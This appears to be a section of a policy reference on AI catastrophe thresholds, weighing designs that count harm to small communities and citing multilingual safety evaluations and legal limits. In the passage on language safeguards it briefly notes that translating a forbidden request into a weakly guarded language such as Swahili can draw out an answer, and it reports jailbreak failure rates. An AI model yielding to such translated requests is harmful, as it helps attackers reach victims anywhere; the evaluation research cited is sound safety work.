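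### What researchers have proposed

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to identify the AI risks that developers and governments should refuse to accept. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious use of dangerous capabilities. They widened it after a workshop with outside experts, and the February 2025 version also includes inequality, economic loss and severe harm to human rights. It counts harm from a chain of events or several failures at once, not only from a single incident.

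Raman and colleagues at Berkeley also give a reason to consider who is harmed. They argue that governments should not leave companies to decide how much risk is tolerable, partly because infrastructure damage that a richer country could afford to bear may be catastrophic elsewhere. They add that a model that works worse for some subpopulations may cause deep resentment, depending on how those people have been treated in the past.

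Their recommended thresholds are less definite. A model crosses the threshold for discrimination if its bias exceeds industry standards for fairness and leads to a substantial disparity in outcomes. As a guide, they suggest that a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between two groups' outcomes usually indicates little disparity. If a lender's model approves 60 percent of majority applicants and 45 percent of minority applicants, the ratio is 0.75, below that range. US employment regulators have used a similar "four-fifths" rule since 1978.

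A ratio can reveal unfair treatment of a small minority because it does not depend on how many people the model rejects. Raman and colleagues also suggest standard size bands for groups, such as "micro" for fewer than 500 people, but do not set a separate threshold for each band. Their threshold for economic disruption still requires "large subpopulations" to become impoverished, so impoverishing one village would not meet it.

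Newer proposals address parts of the problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends rapid action to contain harm in urgent situations with fairly localised impacts. That could help a small community once something has gone wrong, but it does not identify which risks a company should look for beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends reporting safety results separately for each language. Famine monitoring remains a closer model than either of these for a rule that counts deaths as a share of a community.

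### A second test for small groups

A proportional trigger would work beside the existing total, and a harm that met either test would count. The rule below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has proposed it as law. An incident is a catastrophe if

total deaths > 50, or

deaths in any listed group ≥ the larger of 10 and 5 percent of its members

California's $1 billion financial test does not change. In case B, 5 percent of 400 is 20, so the threshold drops from 51 deaths to 20, and the community's 40 deaths cross it. Case A still crosses because of its total, and case C because of its financial loss. Case D does not cross because nobody dies.

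| Members of the group | Deaths needed to meet the group test | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Cannot meet it | None |
| 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 250, though 51 deaths already meet the total test | 5% |

The group test makes a difference only for groups of up to about 1,000 people, because 5 percent of any larger group is more than 50 people, which already meets the total threshold. If OpenAI added the same test to its threshold of thousands of deaths, read as 2,000, the test would make a difference for groups of up to 40,000. A proportional test therefore adds the most protection for small groups when the total threshold is high.

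A similar test for money could, for example, count a loss if it reached both $10 million and 10 percent of a listed group's yearly consumption. The households in case D together consume $200 million a year and lose $80 million, or 40 percent of that, so their loss would count if they formed a listed group. It probably would not count if they lived in 20 different countries.

To apply the rule after an incident, officials would need only the number of deaths in the group and its population beforehand. Applying it before a model is released is much harder. At least one listed village has 200 residents or fewer, and any poison that can kill ten people could kill ten there. If companies had to consider every such possibility, the rule would amount to a threshold of ten deaths for any attack in which the attacker chooses the target.

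SB 53 covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, which might exclude a purely hypothetical attack on a village. A clearer law would require some reason to expect harm to the particular group, such as threats against a religious minority or vulnerable software in a water system that serves a single town.

### Where does a group begin and end?

Without its list of groups and its minimum of ten deaths, the group test would count every fatal incident as a catastrophe, because an assessor could always draw a group around the victims. For example, if a man who lives alone dies, his household has lost all its members. This is the partition problem, which arises when people may divide a population however they like.

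The minimum of ten deaths rules out the man who lives alone, but an assessor could still define a group to fit the deaths. If ten strangers in ten cities died after following the same bad advice, the assessor could define the group as "people who followed the advice" and report that it had lost everyone. The rule would again be a plain threshold of ten deaths. A list of groups without a minimum has a different problem, because a listed hamlet of 20 people would cross the threshold at its first death.

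With both, officials fix the groups before anyone knows who the victims are, and one or two deaths are never enough to cross the threshold. The list also prevents the opposite manipulation, in which a company makes the 40 deaths in case B look minor by comparing them with the population of a whole county. In a county of 20,000 people, the share would fall from 10 percent to 0.2 percent.

With the minimum in place, a settlement of nine people could lose everyone without meeting the test. Legislators could make an exception for any listed community that suffers such a loss, as long as they kept single households off the list.

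A list of places is the easiest to draw up. The United States has about 19,500 incorporated cities, towns and villages, and the census already counts their residents. Roughly four in ten have fewer than 500 people. But this list would miss a religious minority spread across several towns, or the speakers of a language who have moved to different cities.

An independent commission could draw up a list of groups, starting with the places in the census and letting other groups apply. It could ask whether a group's members depend on shared institutions that the survivors of a disaster could not easily replace. This test would exclude three million nurses but might include a small language community. The commission would have to publish its reasons and revise the list regularly. The list needs each group's name and approximate size, but not the names of its members, which a hostile government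 could misuse.

AI companies should not draw up the list of groups, because choosing larger groups would make their results look better. National governments may also be a poor choice when a group is a minority they mistreat. Myanmar did not let people register as Rohingya in its 2014 census, so a Californian commission relying on the country's official figures would have found no Rohingya group to protect.

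### Weights on money losses

Under this design, a harm counts if either the plain total or the total with distributional weights exceeds $1 billion. Case D crosses the threshold because its weighted loss is about $3.9 billion under the British government's formula. Case C crosses on its plain total. The casualty test does not change, so case A crosses and case B does not.

The assessor needs a value of η, a reference level of consumption and an estimate of how much the victims consume. The last of these is the weak point. If a company assumed that the victims in case D consumed $10,000 a year instead of $2,000, the weighted loss would be only about $485 million. Even if the state published standard weights, someone would still have to guess which country and income group the victims would come from.

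Weights do avoid the partition problem. They depend on each victim's means, so nobody has to decide which poor people belong together.

### A cap for the most exposed group

Lawmakers could also require a developer to show that its model does not put any listed group in too much danger. Under the British limit for industrial hazards, no group's members could face a yearly risk of death from the model above 1 in 10,000. An attack like the one in case B would kill one villager in ten, so the model would exceed this cap if it made the yearly chance of such an attack higher than 1 in 1,000. In case A, each person's risk is only 1 in 5 million even if the attack is certain. Lawmakers would therefore have to keep the existing threshold for total deaths alongside the cap, or the attack in case A would not count even though it kills more people.

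A cap is most useful when a developer can predict who will be exposed. Suppose 20,000 people ask a model for medical advice in a language it handles badly. In a given year, 5 percent of them ask about something that could kill them, the model gives dangerous advice to 3 percent of those, and 10 percent of the people who receive it follow it and die.

yearly risk = 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700

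That exceeds the cap, although it means only three deaths a year. If the company's other 100 million users each face a risk of one in a million, the average for all users is 1.03 in a million, which barely reflects the danger to the 20,000. SB 53 would also need to list more pathways to cover this case.

All this depends on probabilities that companies can't yet estimate well. The cap is weakest against an attacker who may strike any of thousands of similar villages, because each village's risk stays low. The cap also doesn't cover case D unless legislators add a separate cap on the chance of financial ruin.

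### Rights without numbers

Another approach is to list violations so grave that the number of victims does not matter. Raman and colleagues come close to this in their section on toxic content, where one threshold is a model output strongly linked to large-scale violence or to "violating human rights". Only the violence criterion depends on scale.

A test of this kind could cover harms that have no death toll or price, such as sexual images of a minority's women made to drive them out of politics, as well as a model that helped organise the persecution of a group like the Rohingya. Which of the four cases cross the threshold depends heavily on the wording. If every violation of the right to life counts, cases A and B both cross, but so does a single murder. If the law lists only genocide, persecution and similar crimes, cases C and D would not cross, and case B would cross only if the attackers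 chose the villagers for who they were, rather than choosing the village because its well was unguarded.

Assessors would do less arithmetic but need more evidence about motive, group membership and legal requirements, and they would disagree more. Europe's Code of Practice illustrates the danger, because a company can accept that discrimination is serious and still decide that it is not a systemic risk. A short list of grave crimes would be more predictable, but it would not cover poor families who lose their savings to ordinary theft.

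### The same threshold, with the victims broken down by group

The least ambitious design leaves the threshold unchanged and requires companies to report who would bear the harm, what share of each group would die, and how large the losses would be compared with the victims' incomes. Cases A and C would still cross the threshold, and cases B and D still would not.

If companies had to report only on risks that already crossed the threshold, they would never have to mention case B. The reporting duty therefore needs its own, lower threshold, perhaps ten deaths or $10 million.

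The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to report safety test results by language, type of harm and disagreement between graders, rather than reduce them to one score. A regulator could ask for estimates of harm in the same form. Companies would have to collect some new data, but they would not need to agree on η or on what share of a village must be harmed for an event to count as a catastrophe.

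Nobody has to act on the report, so a company could record that its model endangers a small community and release the model anyway.

### Expected harm, one group at a time

Several of these designs need an estimate of how much harm a model would add for each group. In the formula that Anterola and colleagues use for each route of attack, a second subscript, g, can stand for the group that suffers the harm:

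E[H_gj] = N_gj × P_gj × h_gj

Here N_gj is the yearly number of attempts by route j that threaten group g, P_gj is the chance that one succeeds against it, and h_gj is the harm the group suffers from a success. The harm that AI adds for the group is then

ΔE[H_g] = Σⱼ (E[H_gj] with AI − E[H_gj] without AI)

Suppose a model adds $40 million a year to the fraud losses of each of two groups. The first group's 20 million households lose $2 each on average, while the second group's 20,000 households lose $2,000 each, as much as each family in case D consumes in a year. The original formula would give only the $80 million total.

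Harm per success is the easiest of the three terms to estimate. Census and income data show roughly how many people live in a place and how much they can afford to lose, at least in countries with good statistics.

The number of attempts is the hardest to estimate, because criminals keep their plans secret. Reports from some victims help. The FBI, for example, breaks down its internet-crime complaints by age and state, and people over 60 reported losses of about $4.9 billion in 2024. But many victims never file a complaint, and the figures do not cover the world outside the United States.

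The chance of success depends partly on how well a model's safeguards work and partly on how well the group can defend itself, and researchers have published evidence on both.

### Do safeguards work equally well in every language?

Weak safeguards in Swahili generally raise the risk of deliberate attacks for everyone, not just Swahili speakers. A criminal in London can translate a forbidden request into Swahili, get an answer and attack someone in London. The weakness affects Swahili speakers in particular when they use the model themselves, for example if it gives them dangerous advice that it would not give in English.

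The evidence does not support applying the same correction to all smaller languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports on a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, found that protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) was generally weaker outside English. But in Kiswahili, the results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

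Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of models from five families in ten languages, putting each prompt to each configuration ten times and collecting 1.9 million responses. OpenAI's GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of the prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. The team found that poor comprehension of the other languages explained very little of Grok's difference.

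Results for Korean are also mixed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information, and found that the models gave less harmful help in Korean than in English. When the researchers asked directly, without jailbreaks, closed models still gave slightly less harmful help in Korean, but open models gave more. A regulator would therefore have to test each model separately, and again whenever the developer changed it.

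For most groups there is no test data yet. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and public tests for biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks are mostly in English. Yong and Kreutzer (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety and found a growing gap between English and other languages. Grades given by AI models may also be unreliable in some languages. In the Singapore-led test, they differed noticeably from human experts' grades in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu.

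Statistical methods may fill some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues separate a model's general safety from the difficulty of each prompt and each language. Even when they left out all the data for one language, their method would rank a safe response above an unsafe one about 87 percent of the time. That is encouraging for languages like the ten in the study, but it is little evidence that the method would work for a language with 20,000 speakers and almost no written text.

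### Who gets the best defences first?

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. The project started with roughly 50 partners, and all 12 named launch partners were headquartered in the United States. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including a few in India (Free Press Journal, *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, 2026).

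Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by the number of people at risk makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with limited access. It also means that the order of protection depends on total numbers, much as the thresholds do, so a bank with 5,000 customers would be protected late. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that countries without early warning have to manage the effects of decisions they had no part in.

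The effect on small and poor groups is less clear than this suggests. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large US firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. A poor family benefits when Microsoft or Google fixes software on the family's computer or phone, if the device is new enough to receive the update.

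Some help also reached other companies' customers. Outside researchers who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. People who depend on software that neither group examined, such as a payment app used in one small country, probably gained the least.

Putting these results straight into the formula as a lower P would be wrong. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but the number they exploited did not change. Mosk also counted flaws rather than victims, and could not see whether users installed the repairs.

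Anterola and colleagues use an exposure factor to account for limits on who can use a model. Restricting access keeps out attackers everywhere, but it may also keep out a small group's own defenders. The restriction then protects that group less than a single factor suggests, so the exposure factor should have a group subscript too.

### Dilution, gaming and false precision

Critics could say that extra triggers would distract companies from weapons that might kill millions. The combined rule would add little work after an incident, because the only incidents it would newly count as catastrophes are those with 10 to 50 deaths in total, mostly in communities of up to 1,000 people. It could add a lot of work before release, unless the law required a reason to expect harm to the group.

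The response to a smaller harm can also be milder. Raman and colleagues think some thresholds should lead to stronger risk management instead of an immediate halt. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for the most important languages, basic testing for others and a minimum standard of safety for the rest. A law could similarly vary the assessment it requires for harm to groups, with a short one when only the group test applies and a full one when the total is high.

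Companies might game the rule by combining small groups into large ones, which a public list of groups and standard population figures would prevent. They might also assume that victims have average incomes, which standard weights would limit. Some might stop serving people whose language makes the results look bad. This is harder to prevent, though a regulator could ask a company to report a withdrawal and explain who would lose access. Groups also have an incentive to game the rule, since their leaders may want the recognition of being listed.

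False precision is the most serious of the three problems. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as illustrative, and their formula needs three values for each route of attack. An assessor who used ten routes would need 30 values, and estimating them separately for 100 groups would take 3,000, most of them guesses. Ziosi and colleagues also find that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, so a company may publish results to the nearest dollar that leave out a route it missed.

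Small groups suffer most from poor data. If a model fails 3 of 100 safety prompts in some language, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 percent. Whether the model has crossed a 2 percent limit depends on which end of that range evaluators compare with the limit. In their cyber test, Anterola and colleagues act only when even the lower end is high enough to indicate a real ability. Applied to groups, that approach would give the least protection to the people researchers know least about. Raman and colleagues suggest that evaluators collect a larger sample when the range overlaps the threshold. That is fairer to small groups but more expensive, and for a rare language there may be too few qualified testers.

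### Would US law allow it?

A state that put racial or ethnic groups on its list would face strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply when a government classifies people by race. The state would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws that face this test fail. Saving lives might count as a compelling interest. When the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard in 2023, it recognised preventing imminent and serious dangers in prisons as one. The state would still have to explain why it could not list places instead.

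A list of every town and village, or a weight based on income, is legally much safer. Courts usually ask only whether such a rule has a rational basis, and in 1973 the Supreme Court refused to apply strict scrutiny to a school-funding system that left poorer districts with less money. Since 1976 it has also held that a neutral law that affects racial groups differently violates equal protection only if challengers show that legislators intended to discriminate.

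Native American tribes are a special case because in 1974 the Supreme Court treated a federal hiring preference for members of recognised tribes as a political classification, not a racial one. Congress could probably name tribes in a federal threshold, but a state would have less freedom to do so.

Disparate-impact law makes some practices illegal because of their unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. It applies mainly to fields such as employment and housing, so it would not require an AI threshold to consider distribution, but it shows that American law already does so in some fields. Its future at the federal level is uncertain because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing it.

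A company that tried to equalise harm could also break the law. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had discriminated against firefighters, most of them white, when it threw out a promotion test because of the racial pattern in the results. By the same logic, a developer would take a serious legal risk if it changed its model's decisions according to a user's race. Strengthening the model's safeguards in a language where they are weak, for everyone who uses that language, would not raise that problem.

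Reporting harm by group creates a different risk. Plaintiffs could use a company's figures against it, so some companies would prefer not to measure harm by group. A legislature could let companies give the most detailed figures to the regulator in confidence, but the people those figures concern would then be unable to see them.

### The five designs compared

The table assumes that the community in case B is on the list of groups and that each new test applies alongside the current tests of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion.

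| Design | What it adds | Cases that cross | Data it needs | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional trigger | Deaths in a listed group reach the larger of 10 and 5% of its members | A, B and C; D only with a money version | Each group's size and deaths | Someone must draw the list, and victims are hard to predict |
| Distributional weights | Weighted losses exceed $1 billion | A, C and D | Victims' consumption, a reference level and η | Companies must guess the incomes of unknown victims |
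| Cap for the most exposed group | Yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for any listed group | A and C; B if the yearly chance of the attack exceeds 1 in 1,000 | Probability of harm for each group | Estimates are unreliable, and a random target has a low risk |
| Rights-based trigger | A grave violation from a short list, whatever the number of victims | A and C; B if the attackers chose the villagers for who they were | Evidence of motive and group membership | Assessors may disagree |
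| Reporting by group | A breakdown of who would bear the harm | A and C | Estimated harm, size and income of each group | Nobody has to act on the report |
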